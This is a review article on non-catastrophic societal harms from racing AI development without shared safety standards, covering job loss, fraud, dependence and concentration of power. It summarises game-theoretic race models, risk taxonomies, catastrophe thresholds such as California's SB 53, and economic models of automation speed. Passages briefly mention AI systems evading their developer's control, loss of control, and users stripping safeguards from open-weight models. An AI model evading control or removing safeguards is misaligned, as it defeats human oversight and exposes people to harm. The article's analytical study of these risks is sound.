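# Societal Harms Short of Catastrophe from Fast AI Development Without Shared Safety Standards

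## The claim, the harms it covers and the terms it uses

Companies in several countries are competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence, mostly under safety rules they wrote for themselves. Many researchers and some people in the industry argue that this will harm whole societies even if no catastrophe follows. The harms they cite include lost jobs, weakened skills, dependence on chatbots, less reliable public information, more fraud, strained power grids and the concentration of wealth and influence in a few firms. A separate literature deals with the chance that AI kills very large numbers of people or escapes human control. The two literatures overlap, and they are hard to compare partly because writers draw the line between them in very different places.

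"Advanced AI" in these debates usually means general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots that write both prose and computer code are a familiar example. Governments started the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

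Societal-scale harm is harm to a large part of a population or to an institution that many people rely on. It may come from one event, such as a fault in a model that many hospitals and banks use, or from many small ones, such as ten million separate scams. A safeguard is a test, design choice or restriction meant to prevent harm from an AI system. A shared safety standard is a requirement on testing, safeguards or release that applies to all competing developers, either by law or through an agreement they keep. A company's own safety policy, however strict, is not a shared standard, because its rivals are free to ignore it.

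### Two steps and a separate route

The argument makes two linked claims and a separate third one. The first is that developers take less care when they compete without shared standards. The second is that this reduced care causes societal-scale harm. The third, called the speed route, is that fast development or adoption does harm even when the products are safe, because people and institutions cannot adjust in time.

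The first step relies on the economists' idea of an externality, a cost of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in what the company spent on its product. Or suppose, with invented numbers, that one more month of testing would cost a developer $20 million in sales and spare other people $100 million in losses. Society as a whole would gain from the extra month, but a developer that counts only its own money would skip it, even if it had no rivals.

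Race dynamics make this worse. The term means the pressure on each developer to move faster or take less care because rivals might get ahead. If a competitor launches a similar system during the month of testing, some customers leave for good, and the month costs perhaps $60 million. A conscientious developer that would have given up $20 million to protect strangers may be unwilling to give up $60 million. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call this a collective-action problem because the developer that slows down bears the competitive loss alone, while the benefit goes to society at large. Their work is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and read one another's reasons in between. Bengio and colleagues extend the reasoning to governments, which may hold back from safety measures if they think other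 countries are not adopting comparable ones.

A shared standard is supposed to help because, if every competitor must spend the month on testing, none loses customers to the others by doing so. The externality remains, since the strangers' losses still do not appear in any developer's accounts. Liability law could change that by making developers pay for the harm, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

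The second step can be true without any rivalry, since a careless monopolist's chatbot would give the same dangerous medical advice as a careless competitor's. It can also be false when the first step is true. The tests that developers skip under pressure might have found little. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict what it does in use. Or the people who misuse one system might have found another tool anyway.

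A translation system that works flawlessly and lacks no safeguard can still cause harm by the speed route. If it spreads through the economy in two years, translators who could have retrained or retired over fifteen lose their income at nearly the same time. Bengio and colleagues write that workers and policymakers will have more time to adapt if capabilities improve gradually and adoption is slow. They see a similar mismatch in government, where major legislation takes years while the best systems improve from month to month. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

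Rivalry may well set the pace, in which case the same race contributes to both the chain and the speed route. The two would still need different remedies. A rule that every developer must test for dangerous errors would not help the translators unless it also slowed the release.

The three claims also need different evidence. The first needs evidence that developers take less care as rivals get closer, or more care once a rule binds everyone. Mathematical models can show that self-interested developers would behave this way under stated assumptions, and experimenters can observe volunteers in an artificial race. Company records offer more direct evidence, for instance if they show that managers cut a test short in the week of a competitor's launch. Even then, it is hard to know what the company would have done without the competitor.

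For the second step, it is useful to compare the same system with and without a safeguard. A rising count of AI-assisted scams is evidence of harm, but it does not show whether a more careful developer would have prevented any of them. Scale also matters, and a court file that provides very good evidence about the cause of a single death may provide very little about how many people are in the same position.

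Evidence for the speed route would show that the same technology did more harm in places or trades where it spread faster. Job losses alone are not enough, because slow automation also removes jobs and the claim covers only the extra harm caused by the pace. The product must also have been working as intended; otherwise the case belongs under the second step.

### The range of harms

The table lists the harms that people include in this argument. The descriptions draw on Bengio and colleagues and on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, an online catalogue. The third column gives a hypothesis about how haste or missing standards might lead to each harm.

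| Harm | What it consists of | How haste or missing standards would cause it | Part of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and inequality | Automation of work, worse jobs, income moving from workers to owners | Firms automate tasks faster than workers can retrain or new kinds of work appear | Speed route |
| Skills and autonomy | People losing practice at thinking and deciding for themselves | Schools, employers and governments adopt AI before anyone knows its long-term effects | Mainly speed route |
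| Mental health and dependence | Emotional reliance on chatbots, withdrawal from other people | Developers competing for users release emotionally engaging products without studying long use | Both steps |
| False information | Wrong answers that people believe, loss of a shared picture of events | Developers release unreliable systems, and fakes spread before tools to detect them | Both steps and speed route |
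| Fraud and cybercrime | Scams, blackmail, malware, break-ins | Developers ship weak safeguards, and criminals pick the system that refuses least | Both steps |
| Discrimination and privacy | Unequal treatment of groups, leaks of personal data | Developers skip checks on training data and on results for different groups | Both steps |
| Market and political power | A few firms or states controlling AI and its gains | An early lead compounds before regulators or voters can respond | Speed route |
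| Energy and environment | Electricity use, materials, carbon emissions | Developers build data centres faster than clean power can grow, and others bear part of the cost | Speed route, with an externality |

The word "shared" matters most in the fraud row. If nine developers block requests for scam messages and the tenth does not, criminals will use the tenth. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, add to the problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall these models after release, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. A standard that binds most developers might therefore achieve much less than most of the benefit of one that binds them all.

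Harms involving jobs, power and energy do not depend on careless design, so someone who accepted both steps but rejected the speed route would have little reason to expect them. Better safeguards on the models would probably not reduce these harms much. Bengio and colleagues recommend layering safeguards so that one catches what another misses, but they add that this approach may play a smaller role for risks that come from widespread use.

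### Two ways of sorting the risks

The 2026 Safety Report sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The report has sections on two of these, the labour market and human autonomy. Roughly, the second step concerns the first two groups, and the speed route concerns the third.

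"Systemic" means something different in this report than in European law. In the EU's AI Act, the word refers to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would fit that description, whereas Bengio and colleagues would classify the danger as malicious use.

The 2026 edition also covers less than its predecessor. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, lists that edition's systemic risks: labour markets, a global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. The first edition also covered bias, under malfunctions. The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to other assessments, including one by a United Nations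 panel. Market concentration no longer has a section either. Three rows of the table above (discrimination and privacy, market and political power, energy and environment) therefore have no section in the best-known international review. This was a decision about scope and does not imply that those harms are small.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to collect what others had already listed. In its March 2026 version their database holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and they sort these in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy goes by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether anyone intended the result, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy goes by the kind of harm and has seven domains:

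- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, and the average framework covers only 8 of them, so two people who both worry about "AI risk" may be worried about different harms. The database records neither likelihood nor severity, so the number of entries under a heading does not indicate how bad the harm is.

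The Domain Taxonomy includes "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" among its 24 subdomains, alongside fraud and discrimination, as if they were also harms. Competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race and so become more likely to release unsafe systems, is very nearly the first step of the argument. Governance failure, in which rules do not keep pace with AI, is close to the speed route. Saeri and colleagues used the same list and asked their experts to rate the severity of every item. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something that makes the other risks more likely and more severe. Their arrangement is better for testing the argument, because counting racing as a harm makes the claim that racing leads to harm true by definition.

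### Where catastrophe begins

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm above some very high threshold, and non-catastrophic harm is societal-scale harm below it. But the thresholds in use differ by several orders of magnitude.

The lowest is a legal one. California enacted SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

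- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The number 50 is arbitrary. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives the 50 that became law.

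The Delphi study sets a far higher threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a five-level scale on which catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or a financial loss of at least $100 billion. The scale also includes examples of harms that can't be measured in deaths or money, such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers concede that the examples for a given level may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

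Two other definitions set their thresholds near a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, but only one of them requires deaths. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population across a wide area and recovery remains possible. One of their examples is mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies. A forecasting tournament by Karger and colleagues, which Saeri and colleagues use for comparison, set its threshold at 800 million deaths. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is more severe than all of these.

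Suppose, for example, that criminals using AI defraud ten million people in a year of an average of $5,000 each, for a total loss of $50 billion.

| Definition | Threshold in people | Threshold in money | The $50 billion fraud loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amounts only | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Catastrophic |
| SB 53, full definition | The same, in a single incident of a listed kind | The same, in a single incident of a listed kind | Not catastrophic |
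| Delphi study | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion or more | Not catastrophic |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | About 800 million affected | None | Not catastrophic |
| Forecasting tournament | 800 million dead | None | Not catastrophic |

The loss is fifty times the amount SB 53 requires, but it doesn't meet the full definition, because each fraud is a separate $5,000 incident and a human swindler is usually directing the system. An AI agent that stole more than $1 billion in one incident, with nobody overseeing it, would meet the definition.

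The Delphi result is odder, because a $50 billion loss is too large for the "severe" level, which stops at $10 billion, and too small for the "catastrophic" level above it. In the pilot version, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion, so the fraud would have counted. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year, which would have made an ordinary year catastrophic. The experts were judging harm over five years, and five years of this fraud come to $250 billion. The scale sets no period for its amounts, so an expert could reasonably have put the same fraud on either side of the threshold.

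Non-catastrophic harm can still be large. Often it builds up through many repeated small harms rather than a single event. Grey and Segerie call systemic risks of this sort "accumulative", and most of the harms in the first table are accumulative. Under SB 53, separate $5,000 frauds would never add up to a catastrophe, however many there were.

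## Models of rivalry between developers

Economists and game theorists have built many mathematical models of whether developers take less care when they compete without shared standards. Each developer in such a model chooses how safely or how fast to work, and its payoff depends partly on what the others choose. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. In most of these models, competing developers end up more reckless than they would jointly choose to be. But most of the models concern a disaster that ruins the developers along with everyone else, so it is unclear at first how far the results apply to smaller harms, such as a wave of scams, that would not ruin them.

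### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model that several later papers build on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

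A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. On the other side, with n equally matched teams it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

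s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher µ raises it, because cutting corners then gives only a small advantage compared with talent and resources.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

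| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams have more information. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. A leader that is ahead by Δ can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e. If it were any safer, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A narrow lead therefore allows very little safety. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks to make up for their low capability.

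Adding teams does not always increase the risk. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, only weak teams cut corners, and in a large field the winner is rarely weak. With µ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

### Where a safety rule helps the developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a rule that forces developers to be safe would leave them better off. In its model, developers work through a series of rounds, earning a modest income in each, and the first to finish also wins a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing for precautions and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. In each round, others may also discover the unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing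 for that round. A third type of developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. Over time, developers imitate those that earn more.

Suppose the prize is close and much larger than the income from each round, with s = 1.5, p = 0.5, and a prize worth 1 for every round a safe winner needs. Two safe developers share the prize and average 0.5 per round. Two unsafe ones finish faster, which would raise the average to 0.75, but they lose the prize half the time and so average 0.375. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize unless it has a setback, for an average of 0.75, and the safe one gets nothing. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.375 when they could have had 0.5.

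The conflict exists only at intermediate levels of risk. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if the risk p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 at this speed, but imitation favours safe conduct only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between those values, imitation leads developers into unsafe work that leaves them all worse off, so a rule requiring safety would help them. Above 0.78 they act safely without a rule. Below 0.33 they earn more if all are unsafe, so the rule would lower their average payoff. With five developers, the upper boundary rises to 0.94 because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the others.

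The chance of being found out appears in neither boundary because detection costs a developer only one round's income, which is trivial next to the prize. Detection matters much more when the prize is distant and developers live on their current income. The problem can then reverse, with developers behaving more safely than would maximise their average payoff.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulating everywhere can backfire, but they measure "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone outside the race. At p = 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 between them and two safe ones earn 1.0. If the unsafe work also did expected harm of more than 0.2 to other people, a safety rule would benefit society as a whole while lowering the developers' combined payoff. Counting outsiders could also weaken the case for regulation, since some of them would benefit from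 getting the technology sooner.

### Pausing and racing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a flat-out race, whereas Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily in the background, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the leading system stays within what safety research can handle, but once it is beyond that point, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may occur at any time.

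The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
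| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | The firms race, and no lasting joint slowdown is stable |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and restraint are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Restraint is stable, and always racing is not |

Low risk sustains racing because either firm can secure the payoff from racing whatever its rival does. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from a joint slowdown, neither firm will keep to a slowdown. In the middle range of risk, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that never slows. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races on and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up, so it keeps racing despite the small difference. Above the upper limit of the middle range,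 a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a system can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, but in their game a team can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to punish a rival for breaking a slowdown.

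### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes their models more capable. The labs race through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a binding rule makes every lab devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, and that share is set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%.

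These outcomes differ for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality, which arises because a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three, while each lab considers only its own loss. The second is the contest for the prize of commercial leadership, which depends partly on who arrives first. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The three labs together gain nothing from racing for the prize, since one of them will get it at any speed.

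Gan measures the combined effect by asking how much safety an extra month must buy before a lab will accept the delay. With N labs, the month must reduce the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly cost of waiting (0.25%), κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates (0.075) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). For three labs the externality and the cost of waiting contribute 0.75% and the contest 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under the common rule, a month is worth taking if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25%.

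One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If one lab alone adopts the research share that the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, because they still compete with each other. A catastrophe at either rival would ruin the careful lab too. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The careful lab would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would be unlikely to last.

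Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, such an agreement doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power would still cut the risk to about 54%, even though the labs would respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4%.

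All these inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the sensitivity of the contest so that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research. The 18 months is therefore an assumption rather than a result, unlike the 69 months. The labs lose about 3% a year by waiting, which helps explain why the common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule can delay the labs by at most twelve months, the risk falls only to 47%. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Racing remains faster than the common rule in these variations, so the direction of the result is more credible than the ratio of 69 months to 18.

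The models differ on how the number of rivals affects safety. In Gan's main version, capability research takes 11% of computing power with two labs, 50% with three and 95%, the maximum, with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety to speed. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two rivals can be the worst case. With more rivals, loosening safety slightly is less likely to change who wins, but a catastrophe would be just as bad. This result holds when developers value the prize much less than they fear the catastrophe. A lone developer would be safer than two in Polborn's model as well, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether five are worse than three. The case for a rule that binds all developers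 looks stronger than the case for merging a few of them.

### When the harm falls on other people

The disaster in the race models above harms the developers too, but it does not have to be existential. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that Armstrong's model could cover damage that society recovers from, as long as it affects all the firms equally. An accident that led to a complete ban on the technology might affect them in this way. Polborn suggests that the rapid loss of most traditional jobs could count as the catastrophe, if it hurt all the players.

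Fraud, discrimination and emotional dependence mostly hurt people who do not own AI companies. Suppose a firm can gain 10 by cutting its safety tests, which adds expected harm of 45. If the harm falls equally on this firm and two others, the firm bears 15 and keeps the tests. If the harm falls on strangers and the courts make the firm pay for a tenth of it, the firm bears 4.5 and cuts the tests, for a net loss to society of 35. The firm would keep testing only if it expected to pay for more than 10/45 of the harm, or about 22%.

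Fudenberg and Koh find that firms show restraint when risk is high, but this result does not carry over to harms that cost the firms almost nothing. Firms in their model count only their own lost profits, so such harms count as a very low hazard, however much other people suffer, and racing prevails when the hazard is low. Fudenberg and Koh note that a slowdown would be easier to sustain if firms took the rest of society's losses into account.

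Shared harm restrains a firm only if its own caution would prevent some of that harm. If a rival will cut the same tests and cause the same damage anyway, the firm in the example bears a loss of 15 whatever it does, so it may as well take the gain of 10. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops a version of this argument for a winner-takes-all race in which one player's failure ruins both. The loss from ruin appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out, so a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Tan proposes either making the player that deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the prize so that the player who comes second loses less. Liability works because a firm can avoid it by being careful, whatever its rival does.

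The example so far shows carelessness but says nothing about rivalry, since a firm without competitors would cut the tests too. Suppose that with competitors in the market, cutting the tests also wins customers, so that the gain rises from 10 to 20:

| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Cost to the firm | Firm without rivals (gain 10) | Firm with rivals (gain 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | Cuts tests | Cuts tests |
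| 30% | 13.5 | Keeps testing | Cuts tests |
| 50% | 22.5 | Keeps testing | Keeps testing |

Rivalry changes the decision only if the firm pays for between about 22% and 44% of the harm. A real firm chooses how much testing to do, so competition might reduce its care gradually over a wider range. But if a developer pays for almost none of the harm and has no other reason to prevent it, it may already take so little care that competition can hardly reduce it further. The first step would then explain less of the problem.

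Developers may also have less reason to want a standard than they do in some models. In Gan's model, labs are better off under a common rule, and in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms prefer a joint slowdown. But if three firms each save 10 by skipping tests and pay 4.5 in compensation, each is 5.5 better off without a rule. Suppose instead that the 10 comes from customers they take from one another. If all three skip tests, none gains customers and each still owes 4.5, so they would welcome a rule that stopped them all.

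### Buyers who reward safe products

One objection to the first step is that careless companies lose customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept the premise in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noting general agreement in law and economics that market forces give companies reasons to make their products safe. In the example, suppose buyers can see which firms skipped the tests, and skipping them would lose a firm 8 in sales. Cutting the tests would then gain the firm 10 but cost it 12.5, made up of the 8 in lost sales and 4.5 in compensation, so it would keep testing without any rule.

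*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this effect for everyday errors rather than catastrophes. One developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes cost an agency money and damage its reputation, so it pays for extra safety training. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower costs takes business from the others.

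The developer has weaker incentives to invest in safety because its work benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates. It may therefore invest too little. In the model, a minimum safety standard never lowers total safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy's main result about competition concerns the agencies. Because the main model has only one developer, the result does not show that a race between developers would make them careful. The main welfare measure also leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

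The objection is strongest when the buyer suffers the harm and can trace it to the product. A company whose coding assistant keeps breaking its software will notice within days and can switch to another supplier. Askell and colleagues argue that this market pressure fails when buyers cannot find out how likely or severe a failure is, or when a failure hurts people who never bought the product. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse or delayed.

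Many of these harms meet at least one of these conditions. Parents buying a companion chatbot cannot tell whether two years of using it will leave their child lonelier. The victim of a sexual deepfake is usually not the developer's customer, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. Some customers, such as fraudsters, prefer products with weak safeguards.

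## Models in which speed itself does harm

The race models are about how carefully developers work. Studying whether speed itself does harm requires a different kind of model, in which every product works as intended and only the pace changes. Pace is hard to vary alone because a technology that spreads faster is usually also more powerful and eventually replaces more workers. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) isolates the effect of speed by holding the final amount of automation fixed and varying only how quickly it arrives.

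### A queue for retraining

In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, AI eventually takes over 35% of the economy's work. A tenth of that has already happened when the model starts, and the rest follows an S-shaped curve. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. Both paths displace 31.5% of the workforce in total, but the slower path displaces about 2.6% of the workforce a year at its peak and the faster one nearly 9%.

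Displaced workers have to retrain before they find new jobs, and there are only so many instructors, course places and counsellors. With no queue, this takes nine or ten months on average. If U workers are in the queue and the system can handle at most Z a year, the number who finish each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z)).

In the main scenario Z is 2.6% of the workforce, the same as peak displacement on the slower path. The formula then gives these waiting times, if the queue stays at the length shown:

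| Workers in the queue (share of workforce) | Workers who finish per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.56% | 11 months |
| 2% | 1.6% | 15 months |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3 years and 10 months |

Workers in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example through disability insurance or early retirement, and take it if it looks better than waiting. Waiting looks worse on the faster path because the queue is longer. Workers who get through it also arrive together in the sectors still hiring, which temporarily lowers wages there. The share of displaced workers who persistently leave the labour force rises from 8% on the slower path to 26% on the faster one, or from about 2.5% to 8% of the whole workforce.

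The 8% is an input, because Levy Yeyati tuned the model so that the slower path would match an exit rate from a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers. The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show how many of those who had exited later went back to work.

The queue also creates an externality, because each layoff makes other people in it wait longer. A layoff at the peak of the slower path costs the worker's household and society the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings, and it costs the others in the queue a further 1.29 years in total. Five years later, the same layoff would cost the others only 0.46 years. A firm that pays none of these costs may automate at the peak even when society would be better off if it waited.

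The weakest point is the capacity limit, which nobody has measured and which Levy Yeyati explicitly treats as a scenario. If capacity is half as large, 24% of displaced workers leave even on the slower path, and 45% on the faster one. One US federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, a tiny fraction of the workforce, but most people who change occupation do so without it. Governments could also add places as the queue grew, but when Levy Yeyati lets capacity grow by 5% a year, the case against the faster path weakens only slightly. Doubling capacity in advance would change the result much more.

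### Benefits that arrive sooner

The main argument against slowing a useful technology is that it delays the benefits. Levy Yeyati's model accounts for this delay. Productivity ends up at the same level on both paths, so the faster one only brings the gain forward. Before discounting, that is worth about as much as six extra years of the full gain. Whether those six years outweigh the losses in the queue depends on how large the full gain is.

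In the main scenario, AI must raise labour productivity by 7.2% at full adoption for the faster path to break even in welfare, and by 12.0% to break even in market output. Welfare has the lower threshold because it includes the free time of people who stop working, which Levy Yeyati values at 58% of the earnings they give up. The 58% figure comes from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of hours and pay.

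Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two estimates of the gain after ten years, about 4.1% and 9.4%, both based on OECD work.

| Retraining capacity per year (share of workforce) | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, output | OECD estimates that justify the faster path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% | Both on welfare, the higher one on output |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% | The higher one, on welfare only |
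| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% | The higher one, on welfare only |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% | The higher one, on welfare only |

The thresholds fall again in the last row because so many workers leave even on the slower path that speeding up does less additional damage. A slowdown therefore helps less in a country with almost no retraining than in one with moderate retraining.

So the model supports the claim that speed itself does harm, and it does so in all these scenarios. But the model doesn't show that fast adoption is a mistake, because a large enough gain outweighs the harm. The OECD study dates from 2024 and AI has become far more capable since, so the true gain may be larger than either estimate. A gain of 16% would exceed every threshold in the table. But more capable AI would probably also displace more people, and the welfare threshold rises from 7.2% to 9.9% if AI takes over 45% of work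 instead of 35%.

The accounting leaves out some benefits and some costs. It measures benefits as labour productivity, so a cancer drug that arrives ten years early counts only for what it adds to output, not for the patients it saves. It also weighs a dollar lost by a laid-off worker the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder. Someone who cares more about the worker's dollar would want a larger gain before accepting the faster path.

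### Layoffs that shrink every firm's market

Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce what other firms can sell. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses this to argue that competing firms will automate more than is good even for their own profits.

Their model has N identical firms selling to the same customers. Each firm chooses the share α of its tasks to automate. Replacing a worker who earns w with AI that costs c saves s = w − c. The easiest tasks go first, and the difficulty of handing over the rest adds a cost of kα²/2, averaged over all the firm's tasks. Laid-off workers recover a fraction η of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on this industry's products. Each automated task therefore removes

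l = λ × (1 − η) × w

from the industry's sales. The loss spreads evenly over all the firms, so the one that automated the task bears only l/N.

If a firm automates slightly more, it saves s, pays kα in extra integration costs and loses l/N in sales. It stops when the saving no longer covers the other two, at α = (s − l/N)/k. If the firms decided together they would count the whole loss in sales and stop at α = (s − l)/k. The difference is

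l × (1 − 1/N) / k.

With a wage of 1, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use c = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3 as an illustration, which gives s = 0.7 and l = 0.35. With k = 1, the formulas give:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gained per task, compared with no automation | Income workers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all deciding together | 35% | 0.061 | 25% |
| Two | 53% | 0.046 | 37% |
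| Five | 63% | 0.022 | 44% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

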